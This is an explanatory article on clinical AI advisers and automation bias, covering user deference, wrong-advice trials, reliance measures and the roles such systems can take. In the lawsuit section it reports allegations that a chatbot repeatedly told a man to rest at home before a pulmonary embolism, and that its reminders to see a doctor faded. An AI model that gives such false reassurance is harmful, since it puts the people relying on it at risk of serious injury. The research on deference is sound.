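# Clinical AI advisers that users treat as experts: matching their advice to clinical judgement and responsibility

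## What a clinical AI adviser is and why people defer to it

A clinical AI adviser is a computer system that answers medical questions or makes recommendations about a patient's care, but leaves the decision to a person, such as a doctor, a nurse or the patient. Older systems did one narrow job, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram. Many newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language, and people can ask them about almost anything. Their makers usually present them as sources to weigh against other evidence, but users often act on the answer without doing so.

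### Who uses these systems

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Older medical instruments, such as laboratory analysers, produce measurements that the clinician interprets. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, that decision support delivers the interpretation itself, such as a suggested diagnosis or an estimate of risk.

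A patient-facing health chatbot is an LLM, such as ChatGPT, that members of the public consult with no clinician in between. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July announcement of a feature that lets US users connect their medical records. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published five weeks earlier, put the figure at 230 million. Both figures are the company's own, and such a large increase in five weeks suggests that they may not measure quite the same thing.

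Polls give a steadier measure of use. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, reported in March that 32% of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, 29% about physical health and 16% about mental health. In June, KFF (2026) put monthly users at 29%, up from 17% two years earlier. A Pew Research Center survey from October 2025, cited by PBS, found that about two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with about 85% who got it from health care providers. The surveys' questions differ too much to combine their results into a growth trend. In Britain the share is almost three in ten, according to The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors*.

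Clinicians use the consumer products too. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice. Eight used AI daily and another seven several times a week, most often to generate possible diagnoses in unclear cases. They mainly used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service, on their own devices and mostly without a paid subscription. The 17 were volunteers from 48 trainees contacted, so they cannot represent the whole profession. But the interviews show that a general chatbot becomes clinical decision support when a doctor asks it about a patient, whether or not a hospital bought it for that purpose.

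### Weighing advice and accepting it

Users are meant to weigh an adviser's statements against other evidence before deciding, whereas they accept an expert's judgement in place of their own, and the expert is normally responsible for it. The same statement can serve as advice or as expert judgement, depending on whether the user weighs it or simply accepts it.

Suppose an adult has been short of breath since the morning and feels a sharp pain in the chest when breathing in. They describe this to a health chatbot, which answers that the cause is probably a strained muscle or a passing infection, and that rest should help. That may well be right, but the same symptoms can come from a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, which can kill.

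An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a patient weighs the chatbot's answer or simply accepts it. Suppose that one in five people with these symptoms has something serious, and that the chatbot reassures 80% of those with a harmless cause and, wrongly, 20% of those with a serious one. Out of 100 such people, 64 get correct reassurance and 4 get false reassurance. A reassured patient who weighs the answer should still see about a 6% chance of something serious (4 in 68), while one who simply accepts it will be sure they have a strained muscle.

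Philosophers call a source that deserves acceptance an epistemic authority. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, take two versions of this idea from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. On the milder version, a person may treat someone else as an authority on a question if they rationally judge that the other is more likely to reach the right answer than they are alone. On the stricter version, called the pre-emption thesis, the authority's word gives the person a reason that replaces their own weighing of the evidence rather than being added to it.

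People accept the stricter version because second-guessing a better judge tends to make the result worse. A patient who adjusts a cardiologist's reading on a hunch mostly adds noise. The same argument applies to machines. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, the LLM GPT-4 working alone scored well above the doctors, including those who could consult it. A doctor who copied its answers on those cases would have scored higher than most of the doctors who weighed them.

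That is the best case for deference, but the trial used vignettes, short written patient cases for which somebody had already collected the relevant facts, whereas the chest-pain patient has to choose what to mention. Accuracy is also only part of why people accept what a doctor says. According to Lack and colleagues, patients trust clinicians for their training, experience and knowledge, but a measuring instrument has no expertise, judgement or responsibility, and people trust it as far as its design and record warrant.

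Lack and colleagues are inconsistent in how they distinguish tools from authorities. They first list calculators among the things people do not usually treat as authorities, and later among those to which people regularly grant authority. Their condition for legitimate authority holds up better. It requires the user to understand well enough what the system does and what it cannot do. A researcher who has an LLM summarise articles she picked herself, and who checks the summary against the originals, meets that condition. The chest-pain patient does not meet it, having no idea how often such reassurance is wrong.

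### Judgement, diagnosis and who answers

Clinical judgement means deciding what to do for a particular patient under uncertainty, given the harms, the benefits and the patient's wishes, whereas a diagnosis only names the cause. If the pain does turn out to be muscular, the chatbot's diagnosis was right, but its advice to rest at home may still have been poor because nobody had ruled out the clot. A doctor who orders tests that find nothing may have decided well without ever learning the cause.

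Lack and colleagues argue that medical judgement draws on every available source of information, so one system's output cannot be its sole basis, however good the system. A doctor can watch the patient breathe, measure the oxygen in their blood and notice that they are playing down their symptoms. A chatbot can ask for missing context, and OpenAI says it is improving its models' ability to do so. Sánchez also contrasts clinicians, who can draw out unspoken preferences, with software that works on digitised data, but he says that the contrast is his own proposition and that no comparative study has established it.

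Responsibility also differs from liability. Responsibility is the moral or professional duty to explain a decision and face criticism for it, while liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. A doctor who sends the chest-pain patient home unexamined has acted irresponsibly even if the patient recovers and there is no injury to compensate. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. Sánchez notes that when a clinician decides unaided, an identifiable licensed person is accountable. When an AI system is involved, accountability is spread across the developer, the organisation that deploys the system and the user.

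### Automation bias

Deference means adopting the system's answer without independently judging whether it is right. It does no damage when the answer is right. The way it goes wrong is called automation bias, which is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support.

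It produces two kinds of error. One is an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists, even the most experienced, rated far fewer mammograms correctly. The experimenters had simulated the AI and made it wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a system in clinical use. The result therefore shows that radiologists are susceptible, but it is weak evidence of how often they make this error in a clinic.

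The other is an error of omission, in which the user overlooks something because the system did not flag it. In a study in Britain's National Health Service, ten breast-screening readers caught fewer of the cancers that the AI missed when they used it than when they worked without it. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately included many errors in the test set.

A chatbot doesn't flag findings, but an omission from a list it gives can mislead a clinician in the same way as a missing flag. A general practitioner who asks for possible causes of chest pain and gets eight sensible ones, but not pulmonary embolism, may well feel that the search is complete.

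The word "automation" may be slightly misleading. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount. Awe of machines therefore cannot fully explain why people defer. People who are unsure rely on advice from a source that seems knowledgeable.

### Why people defer

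People most readily attribute this deference to the AI's fluency. Assured, well-written prose may convey more confidence than the answer deserves. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The available evidence is testimony and research on related questions. Seven of the 17 trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed mentioned the danger of accepting plausible-sounding answers uncritically, and three acknowledged that an output had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. Lack and colleagues cite research on witnesses, in which listeners rely on the speaker's confidence even when the account contradicts itself.

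Many LLMs generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and some products show users this text or a summary of it. The steps may not match the process that produced the answer. Lack and colleagues argue that such text makes the system look like a thinking being, and therefore like something users could hand a decision to. Looking like a thinking being is not enough to make users defer, since they would not ask most people to work out a drug dose. They must also believe that the system is a superior thinker. The argument is careful, but the paper includes no experiment to test it.

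In the studies that Lack and colleagues review, almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, but did not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. When an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some participants in one study concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were less swayed by wrong advice.

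The idea that time pressure makes clinicians defer to AI is still a conjecture. Sánchez cites research showing that people can hold only about four items in working memory, which limits how many diagnoses a hurried clinician can compare, and that vigilance falls with fatigue and heavy caseloads. Some of this probably encourages deference, but none of the nine main studies in his review, as he describes them, was designed to vary the time available. Patients are often in a different kind of hurry. Most of those who used AI for health information wanted quick, immediate advice, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026).

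Difficulty of checking looks like the most powerful of the four, though it also hasn't been tested directly. Sánchez proposes it to explain why AI support helped doctors in image-based tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can look at a spot that a system marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis written in prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. One of the German trainees said that noticing a wrong answer requires some existing knowledge. If so, the people with the most reason to ask are the least able to check the answer. The skin experiments fit this, but they compared groups of people and did not vary how hard the answers were to check.

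Experience may not correct the problem either. Lack and colleagues give the example of an AI-enabled washing machine that keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to discount the estimate, because they see how long each load really takes. People seldom get such feedback on health advice. If an AI adviser reassures someone and they recover after a week's rest, they do not find out whether the reassurance was sound or lucky.

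The trainees added a cause missing from the usual list, which is having nobody else to ask. When they work alone in a practice, they ask the AI what they would ask a senior physician in a hospital. This makes the AI's advice hard to judge, because they have no other advice to compare it with. Many patients are in the same position. In the KFF release, about one in five of those who use AI for health gave the cost of care or trouble getting it as a major reason.

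### The label and the conduct

OpenAI describes its health feature as "supporting, not replacing" professional care, and asks users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their provider. In the same announcement, it says its strongest health model performs better on tasks that require careful judgement. OpenAI thus officially presents the product as an adviser and leaves the decision to the user, but describes it partly in terms that would suit an expert.

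In practice, users often go without the second opinion on which the label relies. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health*, citing KFF's March poll, reports that about 42% of those who took AI advice on physical health never followed up with a doctor or other professional. This is weaker evidence of deference than it appears, since some questions, such as what an abbreviation on a lab report means, don't need an appointment. The gap is subtler among clinicians. Fourteen of the 17 German trainees insisted that the decision stays with the physician, but at least one of them was also among the three who admitted to strong influence.

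A lawsuit now raises this mismatch in court, and the alleged events resemble the chest-pain patient's case. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued the company in July 2026, alleging that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him in 2025. The complaint pleads negligence and strict product liability, according to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*. In it, Winters says he followed the chatbot's advice to recover at home in a recliner for weeks, until severe chest pain and breathlessness put him in hospital. Mint's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's ‘take it easy’ medical advice* reports his further allegations that early reminders to consult a professional disappeared over time, and that he stayed at home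 while friends, family and church members urged him to see a doctor.

No court has tested any of this. OpenAI replies that its terms of service rule out diagnosis and treatment, and that it is too simple to attribute a person's medical decisions entirely to chatbots. OpenAI has a point, since Winters had other people's advice and could have taken it. But if his account is accurate, he had stopped giving that advice any weight, which is what pre-emption means in practice. The terms of service left the decision with him throughout, although by his account he had handed it over weeks before.

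## Measuring how far users defer

Researchers measure how far users defer by running a wrong-advice trial, in which users work through test cases and some of the advice contains deliberate errors. Counting how often users follow advice is not enough, because careful and careless users will both follow advice that is right. They behave differently when the advice is wrong and the user would have got the answer right without it, but such cases are uncommon in ordinary use. Interviews are a weak guide because users may not know what swayed them. Winters's account, even if a court accepts all of it, cannot show how often people hand a decision over to a chatbot.

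### How a wrong-advice trial works

The researchers start with vignettes for which specialists have agreed on the right answer, and prepare two versions of the advice for each. For the patient with breathlessness and sharp chest pain, the right version lists pulmonary embolism among the possible causes and recommends tests for it. The wrong version attributes the symptoms to a strained muscle and recommends rest. That error is clinically significant because acting on it changes what happens to the patient, whereas a misspelt drug name usually changes nothing. A competent user should also be able to spot the error from the facts in the vignette, or the trial will mostly measure how much the users know. A thorough trial also includes omissions, such as a list of eight sensible causes that leaves out pulmonary embolism.

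Where the design allows, users record an answer before they see the advice. This shows which answers changed afterwards, but the procedure can itself affect the final answer. A user who gets a second look at a case may correct a mistake without any help, and one who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Researchers can instead leave a gap of some weeks between the unaided and the aided attempt, though a person's answers to the same case also vary from week to week. And if the real product shows its advice at once, a trial that asks for a first answer is testing a different product.

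The researchers then decide at random which users get wrong advice on which cases. The neatest design gives half the users right advice on each case and the other half wrong advice, so that both kinds of advice are tested on equally hard cases. Graders score the answers without knowing which advice a user saw. This matters most for written answers, where a grader who expects a bad answer may score it too harshly.

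Users who get wrong advice should be compared both with users who get only right advice and with users who get none. Suppose users get 90% of cases right with right advice and 70% with wrong advice. If users without advice also get 70%, the wrong advice did not lower accuracy, and users only missed the help that right advice would have given. If users without advice get 85%, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. Many trials leave out the group without advice, which makes their results much harder to interpret.

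Researchers also have to choose how many errors to plant in the advice. If users are right 80% of the time on their own and the system errs in 10% of cases, independently of whether the user is right, only 8% of decisions pair a correct user with wrong advice. Collecting 100 such decisions requires about 1,250 in total, compared with 250 if half the cases contain wrong advice. Even with 100, researchers can estimate how often users keep their right answers only to within about nine percentage points. Planting many errors reduces the number of decisions needed, but it makes the trial less realistic. Users who keep catching mistakes may grow warier than they would be with a real product, and researchers cannot use a trial in which half the advice is wrong to estimate how often patients would be harmed.

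### Two rates and a worked example

Two rates describe what users do when they and the system disagree. The first, *a*, is the share of the user's wrong answers that they correct when the system is right. The second, *r*, is the share of the user's right answers that they keep when the system is wrong. A user who always copies the system has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, while one who always ignores it has *a* = 0 and *r* = 1. Reliance is appropriate when both rates are high.

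Schemmer and colleagues defined these measures in 2023 as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the user's first answer matches the advice, one cannot tell from the final answer whether the user relied on the advice. Both measures therefore exclude these cases.

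In an invented example, a doctor working alone is right in 80% of cases, the system is right in 90%, and their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the system gets wrong.

| Doctor alone | System | Share of cases | Share right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | All |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | *a* |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | *r* |
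| Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | None |

Adding up the right answers gives a joint accuracy of 0.9(0.8 + 0.2*a*) + 0.08*r*. If *a* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.8, a doctor using the system is right in 91.0% of cases. If *r* drops to 0.25, accuracy falls to 86.6%.

The second result should worry a hospital more than it probably would. This doctor abandons three out of four right answers that the system contradicts, yet is still 6.6 points more accurate with the system than without it. A simple comparison of accuracy before and after the purchase would make the system look like a success.

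Beating the system working alone is harder. The joint accuracy has to exceed 0.90, so 0.08*r* must be greater than 0.18(1 − *a*), or *r* greater than 2.25(1 − *a*). With *a* at 0.7, the doctor has to keep more than 67.5% of their correct answers when the system is wrong. If *a* is below about 0.56, even perfect resistance to wrong advice isn't enough, because the doctor has rejected too much correct advice.

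By this measure, a doctor who copies every answer scores 90%, while the doctor who weighs the advice scores 86.6%. The case for deference gets stronger as systems improve. If a system is right 97% of the time, a doctor can beat its accuracy only if *r* exceeds about 8.1(1 − *a*), which is impossible for a doctor who corrects fewer than about 88% of their own mistakes.

But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the 8% of cases in which the doctor could overrule a wrong system include the missed clots, slightly lower average accuracy may be worth accepting. The calculation also assumes that the doctor's errors are independent of the system's. If the same cases are hard for both, they might both be wrong in 6% of cases instead of 2%, with the same overall accuracy for each. The condition would then become *r* > 3.5(1 − *a*), and a doctor with *a* at 0.7 could no longer beat the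 system.

### Both rates among skin doctors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published in August 2026. They built CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks and uses Llama-4 Scout, an LLM that a clinic can run on its own computers, to write answers with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded an answer, saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer. CORA's errors were ones it made itself, not ones the researchers planted.

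The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 171 wrong answers where CORA was right, so *a* was 64.3%. They kept 31 of their 48 right answers where CORA was wrong, so *r* was 64.6%. As the paper says, the doctors were far from copying CORA blindly. But only 48 of the 736 decisions tested resistance to wrong advice, and the 95% confidence interval for *r*, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 51% to 78%.

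CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors using it would have been right more often if they had always copied it. They lost more right answers by rejecting right advice (61 times) than by giving in to wrong advice (17 times). Even if they had resisted every wrong answer, they would still have been less accurate than CORA. The doctors and CORA were both wrong 44 times, compared with about 27 expected if their errors were independent.

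A single value of *r* can combine very different rates. When the doctors judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept 23 of 25 right answers, compared with 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. They also had a higher *a* when they judged that at least one source supported the answer, at 76.9% compared with 34.0%. Doctors who saw support in the sources were therefore more likely to accept both good and bad advice. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, and the doctors rated them after seeing the answer, so those already inclined to believe an answer may have read its sources generously.

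The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so some of the 11.8-point gain may have come from the second look. Multiple-choice questions also make wrong advice unusually easy to isolate because they list the competing answers, whereas a doctor reading free-text advice has to work out the alternatives.

### Mammograms and the missing baseline

The best-known experiment on wrong advice is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. They gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Before the 40 test cases, they read ten mammograms with only correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system.

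Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers, of whom there were only five.

The inexperienced readers had read mammograms for five months on average. They rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Given those beliefs, following the suggestion was reasonable, but it meant that their readings offered little protection when the system was wrong.

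It is impossible to say how few of their right answers the readers kept under wrong advice, because none of them worked without suggestions, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged. Given a group's unaided accuracy *h*, one can estimate *r*, the share of right answers it kept, by dividing its accuracy under wrong advice by *h*. The inexperienced readers kept about a quarter of their right answers if they would have got 80% right on their own, and about half if they would have got only 40% right.

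Unlike Dratsch's study, the small British breast-screening study included an unaided reading, so it could show whether readers did worse with the AI than without it. Sánchez reports that on cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. As a rough estimate, with the AI they caught just over half of these cancers that they would have found without it.

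### Pathologists, trainees and the choice of denominator

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report a figure that looks much milder. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with help from an AI. The AI was an image-analysis model that the team had trained, and its errors were substantial on about half the images. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA test. In 7% of the aided estimates, the experts had been right alone but were wrong after the AI gave them wrong advice.

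That 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start. It differs from 1 − *r*, which is the share of right answers that people gave up under wrong advice. In Chanda's study, the 17 right answers that doctors abandoned under wrong advice are 2.3% of all decisions but 35% of those in which they could have resisted such advice. In the worked example, the doctor who gives up three out of four right answers under wrong advice does so in only 6% of all cases. A supplier could honestly report either figure, so a buyer should ask for the counts behind it.

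For answers on a scale, such as a percentage, researchers often use another measure, the weight of advice. It is the distance the user moved towards the advice, divided by the distance between the advice and the user's first estimate. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, while general practitioners estimating cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%. In Rosbach and colleagues' own statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's first one. The weight of advice shows how strongly people respond to advice, but it is the same whether they move halfway towards a right answer or a wrong one.

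Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by setting a time limit for half the images. Under the limit, pathologists did not change right answers to wrong ones more often, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth. They also relied more on the AI overall. This is some evidence that hurried clinicians defer more, at least in one visual task. Pathologists relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

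Experience had a larger effect in a small study published in October. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared, produced the cases and the risk estimates, and two radiologists checked and edited them. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate, and the version each resident saw was chosen at random.

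Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. On malignant cases, their rate fell from 92% to 48%. The rate for residents in their fourth and fifth years hardly changed, going from 90.7% with a sensible estimate to 89.3% with a misleading one.

Experience appears to help much more here than in Dratsch's results, in which very experienced radiologists still lost a lot of accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference. The residents read findings that were already written out, and the misleading estimates were typically 41 percentage points away from the sensible ones, so an advanced resident could see that the estimate contradicted the findings. When the estimate was misleading, advanced residents' median confidence in it fell from five out of five to one, while junior residents' fell only from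 four to three. This fits the suggestion that people defer when they cannot check the advice, but the study had only ten residents in each group and no group without AI, so it can't settle the question.

### Doctors trained to question the answer

From June to August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the closest thing to a full wrong-advice trial of an LLM, and NEJM AI published it. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, as well as the usual reference sources.

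Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them, according to the trial's public record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which version each doctor had seen.

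The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with errors scored 73.3%. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

The raw gap between 84.9 and 73.3 is 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted gap of 14.0 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The adjusted figure comes from a statistical model that estimates how far apart the groups would have been if they had been alike in other respects. Randomisation makes groups alike on average, but with 22 doctors in each, one group can easily end up somewhat stronger. If the doctors who received the errors would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others on identical advice, for example, the raw gap would understate the harm by 2.4 points, and the adjustment would correct for this. Both figures estimate the same effect, and 11.6 lies well within the interval.

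Both figures probably understate what happened when a doctor read a wrong recommendation. The trial's advance registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), specified a case-by-case comparison of the groups. If the averages cover all six cases and the two groups scored the same on the three unaltered ones, the raw gap on the altered ones was about 23 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The average includes the rest, who could not have been misled by advice they never opened.

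Neither *a* nor *r* can be calculated from these results, because the doctors did not record a first answer and the score combines points for correct answers with points for plausible alternatives, findings that support or oppose each diagnosis, and sensible next steps. The study also had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap between the two groups may be help that the second group missed, and some may be harm.

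Every doctor in the trial had taken the training course. As Sánchez notes, without an untrained group the trial cannot show how much the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial does show that a hospital cannot assume 20 hours of training will make wrong advice harmless.

### Is it the AI or the wrong information?

In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result shows the effect of wrong information in general. A doctor may be misled in the same way by a confident but wrong suggestion from a colleague or a reference work. Both groups in Lahore received their advice from ChatGPT, and the only planned difference between them was whether that advice contained errors, so the comparison cannot show that the source mattered.

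To separate automation bias from the effect of wrong information, a study would need a control group that receives the same wrong text on the same cases but believes a human expert wrote it. Another group would receive the right text under the human label. If wrong advice lowers scores equally under both labels, the doctors are responding to wrong information. If it lowers them further under the AI label, the difference is automation bias in the strict sense. A group without advice would show how much of the fall was harm, meaning a drop below the scores doctors achieve unaided.

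The earlier experiment found similar harm under both labels, so Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right about what the Lahore trial can prove. Swapping the label would still not test everything distinctive about an LLM, because both groups would see the same fluent wording.

The objection matters less to a hospital deciding whether to buy a system. Patients are at risk if doctors accept the system's errors, whatever the psychological cause, and those errors can reach every doctor in the building, unlike the errors of a single colleague. The objection matters more when the hospital is choosing a remedy. If doctors have too much faith in machines, telling them that the system can be wrong may help. If they struggle to reject plausible suggestions from any source, they probably need a better way to check the answer.

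### When the public asks

Measuring deference is more complicated with patients because the system's answer in a real conversation depends on what the user types. Wrong-advice trials avoid this complication because the researchers control the system's answers.

Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026). Each participant tried to identify the likely condition and choose a course of action, such as how urgently to seek care, in medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

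When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them. People with an LLM did no better than the control group on either task.

Deference alone cannot explain the first of these gaps. People who received the models' answers to the full scenarios and copied them blindly would have scored close to 95%. Much of the failure must therefore lie in the communication between users and models, and the researchers also identify this interaction as the problem. The user can leave out a fact the model needs, or can fail to take up the right condition when the model names it.

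It matters which of these happens because each needs a different fix. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model names the right condition in 40% of conversations and users adopt it in 85% of those. Users then end up right 34% of the time, the same as if the model named it in 85% of conversations and users adopted it in 40% of those. The system should ask better questions in the first case and give clearer answers in the second, where users with such a low *a* hardly need a warning against trusting it too much.

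Deference can still do harm when a conversation goes wrong. If the patient with chest pain doesn't mention that the breathlessness came on suddenly, a chatbot may suggest a strained muscle, which the patient may accept without question. The same model would make no error if tested on the full vignette. Researchers running a trial with patients therefore have to save the conversations and grade the advice each person received. Otherwise, *a* and *r* can't describe how that person responded to it.

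Communication explains less of the failure to choose the right course of action, because the models scored only 56.3% on this task even when given all the facts. A user who passed on every detail and copied the answer would still have chosen wrongly in more than four out of ten cases. For the patient with chest pain, going to hospital promptly matters more than naming the clot.

Simulated patients can't safely replace real people in these tests. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor simulated conversations predicted the failures they saw with real people in the trial. A developer who has one LLM play the patient and another the adviser may miss those failures.

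### Results from newer models

The three models in Bean's trial date from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. The trial is therefore a weaker guide to current products, since a model that asks for missing facts might close much of the gap. The Lahore trial should stay relevant for longer because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, so the result depends mainly on how doctors respond to a plausible mistake. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot, and users who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

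Publication dates can make the models tested seem newer than they are. Chanda's study appeared in August 2026 and Dusunceli Atman's in October, but they used Llama-4 Scout and GPT-4 Turbo, respectively. The newest model in the trials described here is ChatGPT-5.1, from late 2025. Qazi's group used it with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested warning cues and again had errors in three of six cases. Anyone buying such a system now would need to run a trial with that system and their own users to learn either rate.

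## Deciding what role the system may have

A low *r* (the share of right answers that users keep when the system is wrong) does more harm in some roles than in others. Suppose a hospital's own trial shows that its doctors abandon a third of their right answers when the system contradicts them. The hospital could still let the system suggest possible causes of chest pain to a doctor who will examine the patient anyway, but it should not let the system decide which patients go home. Four questions help decide the system's role, and the answers depend as much on the workplace as on the software.

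### Four questions, in order

The first question is who will act on the system's answer. That person is often someone the developer did not have in mind, like the German trainees who asked a consumer chatbot about their patients. Sometimes no person acts on the answer, because the output goes straight to a pharmacy. The remaining questions then apply to whoever reviews the cases, if anyone does.

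The system's role also depends on whether that person can check its answer, which takes both medical knowledge and facts about the patient. A general practitioner can compare a list of causes with what she knows and examine the patient, but the patient can do neither. A pharmacist knows which drugs interact but may not have access to the latest kidney test.

A person who is able to check the system's advice also needs enough time to do it. A doctor with an hour for 40 repeat prescriptions has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, she has time for only 15, so she either approves the other 25 unchecked or glances at all 40. In practice, the system is then acting by itself, even if the hospital's contract describes it differently.

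The last question is how much harm a wrong answer could do, which often depends on the direction of the mistake. Sending the patient with sharp chest pain to hospital unnecessarily wastes a day and leaves them with a bill, while false reassurance may lead to their death. This question comes last because the possible harm determines how good the answers to the earlier questions have to be. A weak check may be acceptable if the worst likely result is a week of dry skin.

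### Three roles

| | Adviser to a clinician | Adviser to a patient | System that acts within a narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The clinician | The patient or family | The system, with a clinician reviewing all or some cases |
| Can they check? | Often, if they can see the basis of the answer | Rarely | Only the reviewer can, and only in the cases reviewed |
| Time for checking | Minutes, shared with other patients | Often plenty, but little to check against | None before the action, once review comes afterwards |
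| Main danger | The check becomes a formality | False reassurance | One error repeats across many patients |

The first role is the easiest to defend, provided that the clinician has information the system lacks. The second includes both explaining medical facts and advising individuals. Explaining what a pulmonary embolism is requires no judgement about a particular person, but telling someone that their pain can wait until Monday does. A chatbot can move from explaining to advising within a single conversation, as soon as the user adds "I've had this since the morning".

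In the third role, nobody checks each answer, so limits on the task have to replace the human check used in the other two. The developer restricts the system to a closed list of drugs and to stable patients, and sets conditions under which it must hand over to a person.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing the third role on real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the regulator for that field agrees. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced that a system made by Doctronic, a New York health company, could "legally participate in medical decision-making" (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

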